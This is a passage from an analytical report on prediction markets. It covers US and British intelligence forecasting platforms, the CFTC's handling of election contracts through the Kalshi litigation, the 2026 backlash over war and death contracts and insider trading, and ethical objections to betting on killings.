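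The British platform had advantages that the American market lacked. It belonged to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which oversees how British analysts work, and it ran on an open network, so a diplomat or a police officer could take part. But the evidence for its success was about participation, and Ciocca and colleagues gave no figures on how many reports or decisions used the forecasts.

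Cosmic Bazaar has also ended, according to Adam Siegel, the head of Cultivate Labs, whom the journalist Ingber interviewed for *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*. The free part of the interview gives no reason for the closure. The platform's forecasting work may resume at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. If it does, the British case will resemble the American one, in which a government project moved to a university laboratory and then to a think tank.

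Two platforms still running elsewhere in Europe involve their government customers in choosing the questions. On Glimt, the Swedish prediction poll for Ukraine, Ukrainian officials pose the questions, and Siegel says that some of the results go into Kyiv's analysis of open sources. He is also certain that Russia is trying to corrupt the forecasts. In Germany, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, holds workshops with government bodies on a broad subject, such as the future of NATO's eastern flank. The participants identify signs that would show which way events are moving, and the foundation turns these into questions for its forecasters.

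In *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration that took office in 2025, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that officials who will use the forecasts should help write the questions. The memo blames internal politics for much of the earlier failure, but acknowledges that IARPA chose questions that were easy to write and resolve, which made them somewhat less relevant. It suggests the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which no longer exists, as one of the organisations that could run a new programme.

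### Did the 2003 scandal scare off later sponsors?

Public outrage played little direct part in ending any of these platforms. The classified market had no public users, paid no money and lost its funding after two offices declined to run it. Samotin and colleagues allowed for obstacles beyond their five explanations, but they don't report anyone mentioning the Policy Analysis Market or a moral objection to betting on wars. The later platforms were prediction polls without stakes, so they had no payouts for anyone to object to.

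The scandal could still have done harm indirectly, by making officials wary of the whole idea. The Policy Analysis Market never opened, but the agencies later ran another market for ten years. Popular accounts often go further and treat 2003 as the end of the agencies' efforts. Atlas Institute (2026), for example, wrongly describes the Policy Analysis Market as US intelligence's only attempt, and as a success that Congress killed.

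The record from 2010 onward suggests that the scandal did not strongly deter the agencies. IARPA funded the classified market, ACE and several later contests without waiting to be persuaded. Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015) recounts that the government made the first contact with Siegel's earlier company, Inkling, which made prediction market software, through a call from the Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit that manages federal research. Earlier, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence had kept exploring prediction markets after the scandal, and its research was favourable, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions*.

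A weaker version of the claim may be right. The next market came seven years after the cancellation, and a cautious official had good reason to keep it secret and free of real money. But the agencies had other reasons for both choices. Classified questions need a classified network, and play money avoided conflicts of interest and the legal obstacle to bets between agencies that Hanson's team had met. There is also no way to count the officials who considered a forecasting project in those years and dropped it for fear of the headlines.

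## Why were US election markets tolerated, closed and then legalised between 1988 and 2025?

The intelligence agencies could run a play-money market on their own network without asking a regulator, but anyone who wanted to offer Americans a real-money election market had to deal with the CFTC. Between 1988 and 2025 the CFTC let two small university markets operate, sued a foreign exchange and refused permission to two American ones, then gave up after losing in court. The accuracy of the markets' forecasts had little influence on these decisions.

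### The law on event contracts

The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC authority over event contracts because it counts an event as a commodity if it has economic consequences and is outside the traders' control. From 1974 to 2000 an exchange had to show that each new contract would not be contrary to the public interest. The CFTC interpreted this to require an economic purpose, such as hedging (using a contract to insure against a loss). The agency says in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, that it never blocked a futures contract for lacking such a purpose.

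Congress dropped the requirement in 2000. An exchange can now certify that its own contract complies with the law and list it the next business day. In 2010, as part of the financial reforms that followed the banking crisis, Congress gave the CFTC a limited power to intervene. The agency may block an event contract that is contrary to the public interest, but only if the contract involves one of these:

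- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- a similar activity that the CFTC has named in a formal rule

Under this provision, the CFTC can consider whether a contract is good for the public only if the contract involves one of the listed activities, and elections are not on the list. Blanche Lincoln, the senator who wrote the provision, told the Senate that it would stop people from profiting from devastating events and from gambling through futures markets. Her examples of gambling were the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament.

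The CFTC's own 2011 rule, Rule 40.11, is stricter as worded. It bans any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of the first five activities, without mentioning the public interest. In practice, the agency has always made a separate public-interest finding before blocking a contract. The CFTC didn't define "gaming", although a commenter had asked it to, and its later cases against election contracts depended heavily on that word.

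### Iowa's exemption

The University of Iowa opened its market for the 1988 presidential election. CFTC staff gave it a no-action letter in 1992 and a broader one in 1993. The staff did this without asserting jurisdiction over the market, according to the CFTC's 2008 *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts*, so nobody had to decide whether election contracts were lawful. The faculty who ran the market received no extra pay. Each election market was limited to 2,000 traders and $500 per trader, or $1 million in total, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *KalshiEX LLC v. CFTC* (2024).

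A $500 limit also makes serious hedging impossible. Knowledge Problem's *Prediction Market Petitioners Urge CFTC to "First, Do No Harm"* reports that people lobbying for looser rules thought even a limit ten times higher would prevent it. Iowa's market therefore had almost no economic purpose in the CFTC's traditional sense, and its benefits were research and forecasts.

In its 2008 consultation, the CFTC asked what public interest such contracts served if people traded them mainly to pool information. It received 31 comments and took no further action. This left open whether a good forecast counts as a public benefit, and hedging remained the benefit that the agency knew how to weigh.

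### Hollywood gets its own ban

In March 2010 a new exchange, Media Derivatives, asked the CFTC to approve contracts on the opening-weekend takings of the film *Takers*. The studios objected. The CFTC considered their complaints but approved the contracts that June. It found that the contracts could help the industry manage its risks, since a film's profits depend directly on its takings, and that they were not easy to manipulate. An independent firm would collect the data, and studio employees who compiled the figures could not trade. Two weeks later the agency approved a second exchange's contract on *The Expendables*.

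Congress had already held a hearing on the subject. In July it excluded box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity, and the *Takers* contracts never traded. Congress had similarly banned onion futures in 1958. The film contracts had a hedging purpose and safeguards against manipulation, so they had passed the tests that election contracts would later fail. Congress blocked them anyway because a well-organised industry opposed them.

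### Nadex, 2012

In December 2011 the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex), a registered commercial exchange, certified 14 contracts, four on which party would control the House and Senate and ten on presidential candidates. On 2 April 2012 the CFTC (2012) announced that it had prohibited them all, and it published its reasons in the Federal Register.

The agency first equated gaming with gambling, and trading the contracts with betting on a contest between candidates, which brought the contracts within the list. It then found them contrary to the public interest, mainly because it considered the economic consequences of an election too unpredictable for anyone to hedge with such contracts, and because people could use them in ways that damaged the integrity of elections.

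The Week's *Should investors be allowed to bet on the 2012 election?* quotes a Bloomberg columnist who found it plausible that an investor might use election contracts to insure against higher taxes in a second Obama term. The CFTC was right that this would be crude insurance, because a re-elected president may fail to raise taxes, but imperfect insurance does no harm to the public. Congress had also repealed the economic purpose test in 2000. The CFTC argued that the 2010 law had brought the test back, but in 2026 it conceded that this reasoning had been incorrect.

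### Intrade

Intrade, an Irish exchange with no American registration, was the best-known election market of the time. It belonged to the same group as TradeSports, which had taken bets on Saddam Hussein's capture. In 2005 the CFTC had ordered the group's parent company, Trade Exchange Network, to stop accepting orders from US residents.

The CFTC sued both companies in November 2012, about three weeks after the presidential election. The suit concerned contracts on matters such as the price of gold, economic statistics and acts of war, not the election markets. Intrade told its American customers to close their accounts. In March 2013 it halted all trading, citing possible financial irregularities. Its auditors had found too little documentation for about $2.6 million in payments to its founder, John Delaney, and others, and the company later reported that it was about $700,000 short of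 what it owed customers.

Delaney had died in 2011, so at least some of the trouble predated the lawsuit. Losing the American customers must have hurt the company, but if it had been solvent it could have tried to carry on without them. An exchange that can't account for its customers' money would have been in danger under any regulator. The legal case did not end until 2015. Powell (2015) reports in *Event Prediction Contracts Were ‘Commodity Options’ Within CFTC Jurisdiction* that a federal judge found that Trade Exchange Network had violated the 2005 order.

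### PredictIt and the value of being small

Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked the CFTC in 2014 for permission to run a market in American politics. The university described it as small-scale, not-for-profit and modelled on Iowa's. It would admit up to 5,000 traders to each contract and let each invest up to $850. CFTC staff issued a no-action letter that October, and the market opened as PredictIt.

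Two years earlier the CFTC had ruled that election contracts were contrary to the public interest. The Fifth Circuit's *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023) notes that CFTC staff, in their letter, described PredictIt's operation outside the usual rules as not "contrary to the public interest". PredictIt's questions were much the same as Nadex's, and its traders were no more likely to be hedging. PredictIt differed in the size of its stakes and the purpose of its operator.

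In July 2017, according to the D.C. Circuit, an apparently fake poll put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. Her price on PredictIt fell from 78 to 63 cents that day and ended at 70. If the person behind the poll had bought contracts against her at 22 cents and sold them at 37, he would have made about $580 before fees on $850, PredictIt's limit, or about $680,000 on $1 million in a market deep enough to absorb the trades. A cap doesn't stop people from spreading false information, but it leaves little profit in doing so, and it also keeps customers from losing their savings.

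The academic purpose also helped. A university that runs a market for research has no reason to encourage heavy betting, and an official can approve it as an experiment without endorsing an industry. But the arrangement was insecure, because PredictIt depended on a letter that the staff claimed they could withdraw at their discretion.

CFTC staff withdrew PredictIt's no-action letter in August 2022. They accused the university of breaking the terms, without saying which ones, and told the market to close all contracts by 15 February 2023. Traders, academics and PredictIt's operators sued, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court blocked the shutdown in January 2023. The agency then sent a new letter with some reasons. In July the court ruled that the withdrawal was probably arbitrary because the CFTC had given no reasons at the time, and ordered the lower court to keep the market open while the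 case continued.

The ruling concerned procedure, and the judges did not decide whether PredictIt had broken its terms or whether election markets were lawful in general. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* calls the opinion an important change in the law for other agencies too. A regulator that can't easily withdraw an informal permission has a reason to grant fewer.

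### Kalshi takes the CFTC to court

Kalshi, an exchange that the CFTC had authorised in 2020, did not seek special permission. In June 2023 it certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. According to the CFTC's order on the case, traders had to buy at least 5,000 one-dollar contracts at a time. In an evenly matched race the smallest purchase would therefore have cost $2,500, five times the most anyone could invest in the Iowa market. Some traders could have held positions of up to $100 million. Kalshi barred candidates, paid campaign staff, employees of the parties and major polling firms, and their immediate families.

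The CFTC prohibited the contracts in September 2023. It repeated its 2012 reasoning and added that the contracts involved unlawful activity, because many states make betting on elections a crime. One commissioner, Summer Mersinger, dissented, objecting in her CFTC statement that the economic purpose test appeared nowhere in the statute.

Judge Jia Cobb threw out the prohibition a year later, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024). Her decision came down to two words:

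1. **Gaming.** Cobb took it to mean playing games, or playing them for stakes. The CFTC relied on definitions of gambling, some of which cover staking money on any uncertain event. Every event contract does that, so the definition would bring all of them under a provision that Congress had written for a short list. She added that the CFTC had never reviewed Kalshi's contracts on the Oscars, which are a contest too.
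2. **Involve.** The CFTC argued that a contract involves an unlawful activity if trading the contract is itself unlawful under some state's law. Cobb replied that trading a contract can never amount to war, terrorism or assassination. For those three, "involve" can only refer to the event that the contract is about, and it must mean the same for the others. Control of Congress is neither a game nor a crime.

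Because the contracts involved no activity on the list, Cobb did not consider whether they were contrary to the public interest. She wrote that the case was "not about whether the Court likes Kalshi's product". Her ruling left open whether the CFTC could add election betting to the list by formal rule, as a "similar" activity.

The timing of its lawsuit may have helped Kalshi. Until June 2024, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement while the case was pending, so Cobb interpreted the law herself.

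Kalshi's contracts traded for about eight hours on 12 September before the D.C. Circuit paused them. On 2 October three appeal judges let trading resume. They ruled that the CFTC had not shown that serious harm was likely during its appeal, and said it could ask again for a pause if it found better evidence. They left open the legal question, which they called "close and difficult".

### Were the regulator's arguments sound?

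The CFTC's most serious argument was that the markets threatened elections. One fear was that people would vote for the candidate they had bet on. The D.C. Circuit answered that voters already consider their finances, and that the agency had no evidence of harm from decades of existing markets. A single vote is also very unlikely to decide who controls Congress, so bettors have little reason to vote against their preferences. The nineteenth-century fear that a candidate would bribe a voter by betting with him applies poorly to exchanges, because they don't normally let people choose who takes the other side.

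The fear of false information was better founded. The judges discounted the Kid Rock poll because its long-term effect was almost undetectable, since Kid Rock never ran and Stabenow won. But someone trading on a fake poll can profit if the price moves for only an hour. The CFTC's other example was a trader on Intrade who bet heavily on Mitt Romney in 2012, conceivably to make his campaign look healthier. The court noted that other traders had easily detected the attempt, but people outside the market may still read a distorted price after traders detect the manipulation.

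The court also gave weight to the lack of other examples in 36 years of election markets. Most of that experience came from markets with low caps, so it is of little use in judging an exchange with limits of up to $100 million. The judges applied a demanding legal standard that required harm to be likely, not just possible. Although their ruling is good evidence that the CFTC had not proved its case, it is only weak evidence that the danger was small.

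The court never tested the CFTC's argument about hedging, because that argument concerned the public interest. The CFTC pointed out that the contracts paid all or nothing, settled only every two years, and depended on an event with no direct, predictable economic effect. A business worried about a tariff would rather insure against the tariff itself. This suggests that few firms would use the contracts to hedge, which is a commercial problem for the exchange but hardly a reason to ban them.

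Finally, the CFTC argued that it would have to investigate suspected manipulation connected with elections, a job for which it was badly suited. The D.C. Circuit replied that it could issue subpoenas, call witnesses and refer cases to other agencies. *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now*, a briefing by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports Commissioner Caroline Pham's argument that listing futures on crop yields doesn't make the CFTC take over from the Department of Agriculture. The comparison works for the question of who runs elections but less well for detecting fraud, because the government publishes crop forecasts that the CFTC can use to check a suspicious price, and it publishes no election polls. The agency had made this point itself, and the court answered that markets on government shutdowns also lacked such benchmarks and had not proved easier to abuse.

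### How accurate were the markets?

The Iowa Electronic Markets have the longest record. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reported that in the week before each presidential election from 1988 to 2000, Iowa's prices missed the candidates' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup poll. In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared Iowa's prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

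Erikson and Wlezien, who had also compared the Wall Street odds with polls, objected that this comparison was unfair. A poll in June measures how people would vote in June, and early leads usually shrink, so a 12-point lead is not a forecast of a 12-point win. Once they adjusted for this, forecasts based on polls beat Iowa's prices, although the raw polls had not.

The commercial and larger academic markets had some conspicuous misses. PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton about an 80% chance on the eve of the 2016 election, and in 2022 it gave Republicans about a 70% chance of winning the Senate, which Democrats kept. Neither miss proves much by itself. Intrade correctly favoured Barack Obama in 2012, but only at roughly two to one, when the best-known statistical forecast gave him more than a 90% chance. Rothschild and Sethi's study of Intrade's trading records, which the D.C. Circuit cited, found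 that one Romney bettor accounted for about a third of the money on Romney in the last two weeks and lost nearly $4 million.

Higher stakes did not obviously improve the forecasts. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Prices favoured the eventual outcome 93% of the time on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, an offshore exchange with no cap on stakes. These figures can't be compared fairly because the exchanges listed different questions, some much easier than others. But prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges, which would not happen for long if large sums of money reliably corrected errors.

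This record did not affect the outcome in court. Kalshi told the D.C. Circuit that markets supplied accurate information that polls often could not, and the judges noted the claim without assessing it.

### The CFTC changes its mind

In June 2024 the CFTC had proposed a rule that would have written its position on election contracts into its regulations. After its leadership changed, the agency dropped its Kalshi appeal, which the court dismissed in May 2025, and withdrew the proposed rule in February 2026. No appeals court ruled on whether the 2010 law covers election contracts, so Cobb's reading remains one trial judge's interpretation.

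The agency also loosened its terms for PredictIt. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*, a July 2025 letter removed the limit of 5,000 traders per contract, which academics said distorted the data. The letter also raised the investment cap from $850 to $3,500, the legal limit on an individual's donation to a federal candidate. PredictIt could now grow, but its exemption was much less of an advantage because commercial exchanges could offer the same contracts with far higher limits.

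FX News Group's *Nadex self-certifies Political Party Election Outcome Event Contract* (2025) reports that Nadex also certified new election contracts for listing from 7 November 2025. The CFTC had refused the exchange's first set under the same statute thirteen years earlier.

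## Why did prediction markets face a political backlash in 2026?

Commercial prediction markets grew very quickly after the CFTC dropped its case against election contracts in 2025, and most of the new trading was on sport. Members of Congress from both parties objected to people profiting from war and death, in some cases apparently with inside knowledge. State governments complained that the exchanges were running unlicensed sportsbooks. By December 2026 these critics had made the exchanges withdraw some contracts but had not shut down either of the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket.

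### How big the markets became

Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026, according to the industry newsletter issue *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). The CFTC had put trading on all the prediction markets it supervised at a little over $25 billion in all of 2025. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) gives October volumes for the two firms that total $113 billion.

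These figures probably overstate how much money people risked. Kalshi's lawyers describe the industry's volume as "notional" in a court brief quoted in *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does* (Gouker, 2026). Notional volume normally counts each contract at the full dollar it could pay, so someone who spends $5 on 100 long shots at 5 cents each adds $100 to the total. About $68 billion of Kalshi's quarterly volume involved parlays, which pay only if several things all happen and are often cheap long shots.

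At Robinhood, a share-trading app that also sells event contracts, sport accounted for roughly 85% of event trading in the second quarter and 70% in the third. These shares are inferred from its finance chief's statement that other subjects made up about 15% and 30%. The busiest month was June, during the football World Cup. Event contracts brought Robinhood $173 million in revenue in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier.

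The firms' reliance on sport weakens their claim to be forecasting institutions that serve the public, because no official needs the price on a football match to make a decision, even if that price is an excellent forecast.

### The soldier and the Maduro raid

The best-known case arose from the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. In April federal prosecutors in New York charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, with using classified information about the raid to bet on Polymarket. The Justice Department alleges that he helped plan and carry out the operation. The charges include theft of government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud.

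Van Dyke opened his Polymarket account in December, according to the indictment as reported in Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Prosecutors say he staked about $32,000 under several usernames, including "Burdensome-Mix", and won more than $400,000 (Michigan Public, 2026). Jury selection began on 7 December, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), so no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

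If he held his contracts until they paid out, those sums imply an average price of about 7 cents on the dollar, close to the 5-cent price in Senator Wyden's warning about the Policy Analysis Market. At the odds Van Dyke allegedly got, that market's planned limit of about $100 would have held his earnings to about $1,250. Polymarket had no such cap, so inside information was worth far more there.

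### Contracts on death, war and the president's words

Kalshi's trouble over Iran came from the wording of a contract. Kalshi had listed a market on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would leave office. After he was killed, it declined to pay traders who had bet that he would (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*), citing a rule that death did not count as leaving office. Tarek Mansour, its chief executive, wrote in February: "We don't list markets directly tied to death."

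The contract's exclusion of death kept Kalshi from paying out on a killing, but it angered traders who thought a dead man had plainly left office. It also made the price a poor forecast for anyone who read only the question, because an elderly ruler who serves for life is most likely to leave office by dying.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, gave other examples in the Senate. Polymarket had taken bets on whether NASA's Artemis II mission would explode and on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had told a conference in March that markets on conflicts were a "complicated question", but defended them as a source of useful information.

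Kalshi also ran contracts on what President Trump would say in public. These are easy to abuse because anyone who has seen a speech in advance knows which words are in it. Kalshi paused trading in these contracts in November. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren took the pause as evidence that the CFTC was doing too little to stop insider trading.

### How much insider trading was there?

One prosecution can't show whether insider trading is common. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* investigates this question using Polymarket's data. Polymarket customers trade from cryptocurrency wallets, and researchers can follow each wallet's activity without knowing who owns it.

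The group examined all 78,496 long-shot bets, placed from 12,355 wallets, on markets that had settled by 5 May 2026. It defined a long shot as a stake of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less. It used the name "Orcas" for wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their long shots, and treated them as the most likely insiders. It found 152 Orcas active in military markets, with combined winnings of more than $8 million.

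The Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while large professional traders and automated wallets lost 1% or 2%, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers had selected the Orcas for winning. Someone who puts equal stakes on contracts at 35 cents and wins 75% of the time makes 114%, and more at lower prices, so the high return adds almost nothing to the definition of the group.

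Luck must also account for some of the 152. Two independent bets at 35 cents both win about 12% of the time, and the average wallet in the sample placed only about six long shots.

Two other findings are more informative:

- More than half of all long shots on military and defence markets won, according to the group's earlier report. If the prices had been right, at most 35% should have. This figure covers every such bet, so the choice of wallets can't have produced it.
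- More than half of the Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account, which suggests that many joined to make a particular bet.

Even these have innocent explanations. A surprise attack turns many long shots into winners at once, so many successful bets may reflect only a few events. Trading in military markets spiked around the US and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, and news of a crisis also attracts new customers. Some winners may have been good at reading public signs such as aircraft movements. The researchers could not identify the wallets' owners, partly because some wallets pool many users' funds. One person may also control several wallets, as Van Dyke allegedly did.

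The analysis is good evidence that long-shot prices on military events were too low, and reasonable evidence that some buyers had inside knowledge, but it doesn't show how many did. The group says investigators with subpoena powers should find out who the Orcas are.

Its most worrying finding is that large traders and automated wallets followed Orcas into the same positions around both sets of strikes. These trades move the price closer to the truth, as a forecasting market is supposed to do, but a foreign intelligence service can watch the same price. A market that predicts secret operations more accurately may therefore reveal more about them.

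### The DEATH BETS Act

On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban prediction-market wagers on war. It was the first bill aimed at the industry to pass either chamber. Schiff had introduced it with John Curtis, a Republican from Utah. Senators agreed unanimously to take it out of committee and then passed it by voice vote, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act, banning prediction-market wagers on war* (2026).

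The bill would stop exchanges and clearing houses registered with the CFTC from offering or processing two kinds of contract:

1. contracts that expressly refer to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death
2. contracts whose outcome someone could reasonably expect to depend mainly on a person's death, even if the wording never mentions it

The bill would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, over which the CFTC has had discretion since 2010, and on the other two subjects. This would rule out real-money versions of many questions from the intelligence agencies' tournaments, such as whether a clash in the East China Sea would kill anyone. Prediction polls and play-money markets would be unaffected because they do not trade contracts on a registered exchange.

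The bill has a large gap because its ban applies only to exchanges registered with the CFTC. Polymarket's international site is not registered and does not require customers to identify themselves. Americans are not supposed to use the site, but in October Gouker noted a report that the CFTC had reopened an inquiry into whether they could.

The House had not passed the bill by early December, and the bill will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Nobody in the Senate objected, and the regulated firms have little to lose, since Mansour already says that Kalshi avoids markets on death. But Alfred (2026), in *Kalshi’s Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish*, reported in September that even rules the companies supported had stalled. If the bill lapses, it will probably return, because Democrats won both chambers in November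 and have been the industry's loudest critics.

The other proposals in Washington concern sport, and they threaten much more of the firms' income. Curtis has backed a bill to ban sports and casino-style contracts. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, plans a bill to require state or tribal approval for sports contracts. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants a ban and an investigation. "They call it a 'prediction market.' It's gambling," he said, adding that customers under 21 had wagered $3.9 billion on Kalshi, which accepts 18-year-olds.

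### The states and the Supreme Court

Most American states either license or prohibit sports betting, and many want Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts to their residents. Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, a class of financial contract that federal law places under the CFTC. If so, the CFTC has exclusive authority over them and state gambling laws do not apply.

Federal appeals courts disagree on whether states can enforce their laws against prediction markets. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey, while the Sixth and Ninth Circuits sided with the states. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to review its loss.

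On 7 December Kalshi asked the Supreme Court not to hear New Jersey's appeal for now. It wants the Court to set aside the Sixth and Ninth Circuit rulings and have those courts reconsider in light of new CFTC rules. On the same day Nevada's gambling regulator, which had won in the Ninth Circuit, urged the Court to take up the dispute. Thirty-four states and the District of Columbia also want it to. The losing party in the Nevada case is Nadex, which now trades as Crypto.com. The CFTC rejected Nadex's election contracts in 2012.

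The states say they are protecting the public, but they also have money at stake. Nevada told the Court that the issue significantly affected its economy and jobs, since its licensed casinos compete with the exchanges for bettors.

Some states have already limited prediction markets. Utah brought criminal charges against Kalshi and dropped them after the company stopped offering sports and certain other contracts there. Polymarket began restricting some contracts in Utah after an order to stop (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer ‘Insurance’ Business With Kalshi Cover*). Nevada says it has shut out every unlicensed prediction market it knows of. Cases in California and New York could lead to large financial penalties.

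### The federal government takes the markets' side

The Trump administration has supported the exchanges against the states. According to Kalshi's brief, the federal government has sued to defend the CFTC's exclusive authority and filed arguments in several other cases. The CFTC has meanwhile been rewriting its rules:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October | A rule on licensed sportsbooks and a proposal on event contracts | Keeps ordinary sportsbook bets out of the legal definition of a swap and would write event contracts into it |
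| 23 November | A permanent rule on trading data | Makes exchanges collect information on traders' identities |
| 3 December | A proposal on retail customers | Would add protections for them |
| 4 December | A final rule on contracts that may harm the public interest | Sets out how the CFTC will review them |

*CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes both October steps, which bear directly on the court cases. Judges had worried that if a bet on a football match is a swap, every bet at a Las Vegas sportsbook must be one too. The CFTC's new definition is meant to solve that problem, but courts may not accept these steps, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

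The CFTC's December rule replaces the blanket ban in its 2011 rule with the case-by-case public-interest test that the agency already applied in practice. The agency must begin a review within 10 days of listing and finish within 90 (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). Most sports contracts can stay listed, and several states immediately objected (Johnny K., *CFTC Rule Lets Most Sports Event Contracts Stay Listed*, 2026). The rule also removed the CFTC's written ban on war contracts, two weeks after the Senate voted to put one into law.

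CoinLab also reports that the CFTC will count price discovery, along with hedging, as a benefit and weigh both against the risks of manipulation and inside information. Price discovery is the process by which trading reveals what something is worth or, for an event contract, how likely the event is. In 2008 the CFTC left open whether a good forecast is a public benefit, and it has now accepted, at least in principle, that it is.

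Kalshi has also been advertising its markets as a way to hedge. In October it emailed customers about a property manager in the ski resort of Big Sky, Montana, who had bet that the slopes would open late so that a payout would make up for lost bookings (reprinted in Gouker 2026, *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge*). The company has since launched an insurance-like product for weather and concerts. These are real uses, but parlays are a far larger business, and they don't insure anyone.

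### Why the exchanges survived when the Pentagon's market did not

Schiff's complaint that the markets disregarded "even basic morality" resembled the Senate criticism of July 2003, when Tom Daschle attacked the Policy Analysis Market under the title "Trading in Death". Critics in 2026 had much better evidence, because Schiff could point to contracts that people had traded and a soldier under indictment, while the 2003 critics were describing what might happen on a market that had not opened.

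The Policy Analysis Market had a single sponsor, and DARPA's director could end it in a morning. It had no customers or income, and no politician wanted to defend it. Closing Kalshi would take an act of Congress, a reversal by a friendly regulator, or a defeat in court, and the company can fight all three. Alfred counted more than two dozen federal lobbyists working for it, almost all with experience in Congress. Mansour had personally given money to more than three dozen lawmakers in the election cycle. Blanche Lincoln, who assured the Senate in 2010 that her provision would stop people from using futures markets to bet on the Super Bowl, now works for Kalshi's side.

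Prediction markets can lose political allies, however. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, had advised Kalshi, but the two had parted ways by November, according to *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026). Competitors have also noticed the damage to the industry's reputation. Novig, a smaller exchange, offers only sports markets, avoids contracts on war and death, and requires users to be at least 21.

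Prediction markets have clearly lost standing with lawmakers and state officials, who are best placed to restrict them. Trading figures suggest that customers are much less bothered. The exchanges could drop every contract on war and death and lose little revenue. A Supreme Court ruling in favor of the states would cost them far more, because each state could then bar the sports contracts that supply most of their business.

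## Are the ethical objections to betting on public events sound?

The senators who attacked the Policy Analysis Market in 2003 and the commercial exchanges in 2026 found betting on death obscene, feared that it would pay terrorists, and suspected that insiders would cheat. These complaints rest on different premises, so an answer to one often doesn't answer the others. Some depend on money changing hands, while others would apply equally to an unpaid panel of experts.

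### Profiting from death

The moral objection applies even if nobody acts badly. Its premises are that a contract on a killing gives its owner a reason to hope for the killing, that this hope is wrong, and that nobody should set up a trade that invites it. The political philosopher Michael Sandel makes a related argument in his 2012 book *What Money Can't Buy*. He worries less about what people who bet on strangers' deaths will do than about the dehumanising attitude their bets express.

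*Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) examines cases where a buyer and seller both want to trade but other people don't want them to. In 1998 Californians voted by 60% to 40% to ban restaurants from serving horse meat, though the law still let people kill horses for other purposes. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld local bans on dwarf tossing as an affront to human dignity, despite the objections of a performer who said that dignity meant having a job. Roth lists prediction markets alongside gambling and life insurance as trades that repugnance has limited.

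Roth, an economist, treats repugnance as a constraint on markets that is as real as the limits of technology. He doesn't argue that repugnance is always right, and history gives reasons to doubt that it is. Many societies once condemned lending at interest, which most now accept, and accepted the slave trade, which nearly everyone now finds abhorrent. Roth also notes that repugnance is hard to predict, since politicians denounced the Pentagon's market while other prediction markets thrived.

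Some respectable businesses profit from death, including undertakers and firms that sell annuities, which pay a customer an income for life and so cost the seller less if she dies early. Profiting from death therefore can't be wrong in itself. Someone who shares Sandel's worry can answer that bettors, unlike these firms, provide no service. But bettors do provide one if the price is a useful forecast, so the argument depends on whether people will produce the forecast without a payout.

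Forecasts can often be accurate without real-money betting. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that events priced near 40% on Manifold, a mainly play-money site, have happened about 40% of the time. They also cite a 2004 study which concluded that accuracy depends on motivated and knowledgeable traders, whether or not money motivates them. Volunteers in the ACE tournament forecast whether a clash in the East China Sea would kill anyone, and no scandal followed. That fits Roth's observation that people often accept an exchange as a gift but reject it for cash, as with adoption.

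The ethical objection to cash contracts on killings is sound when an unpaid crowd could produce the same forecast. It is weaker when people would share information only for money, because a better forecast might save lives. But the people with such information are mostly insiders or those planning the harm.

### Paying people to cause harm

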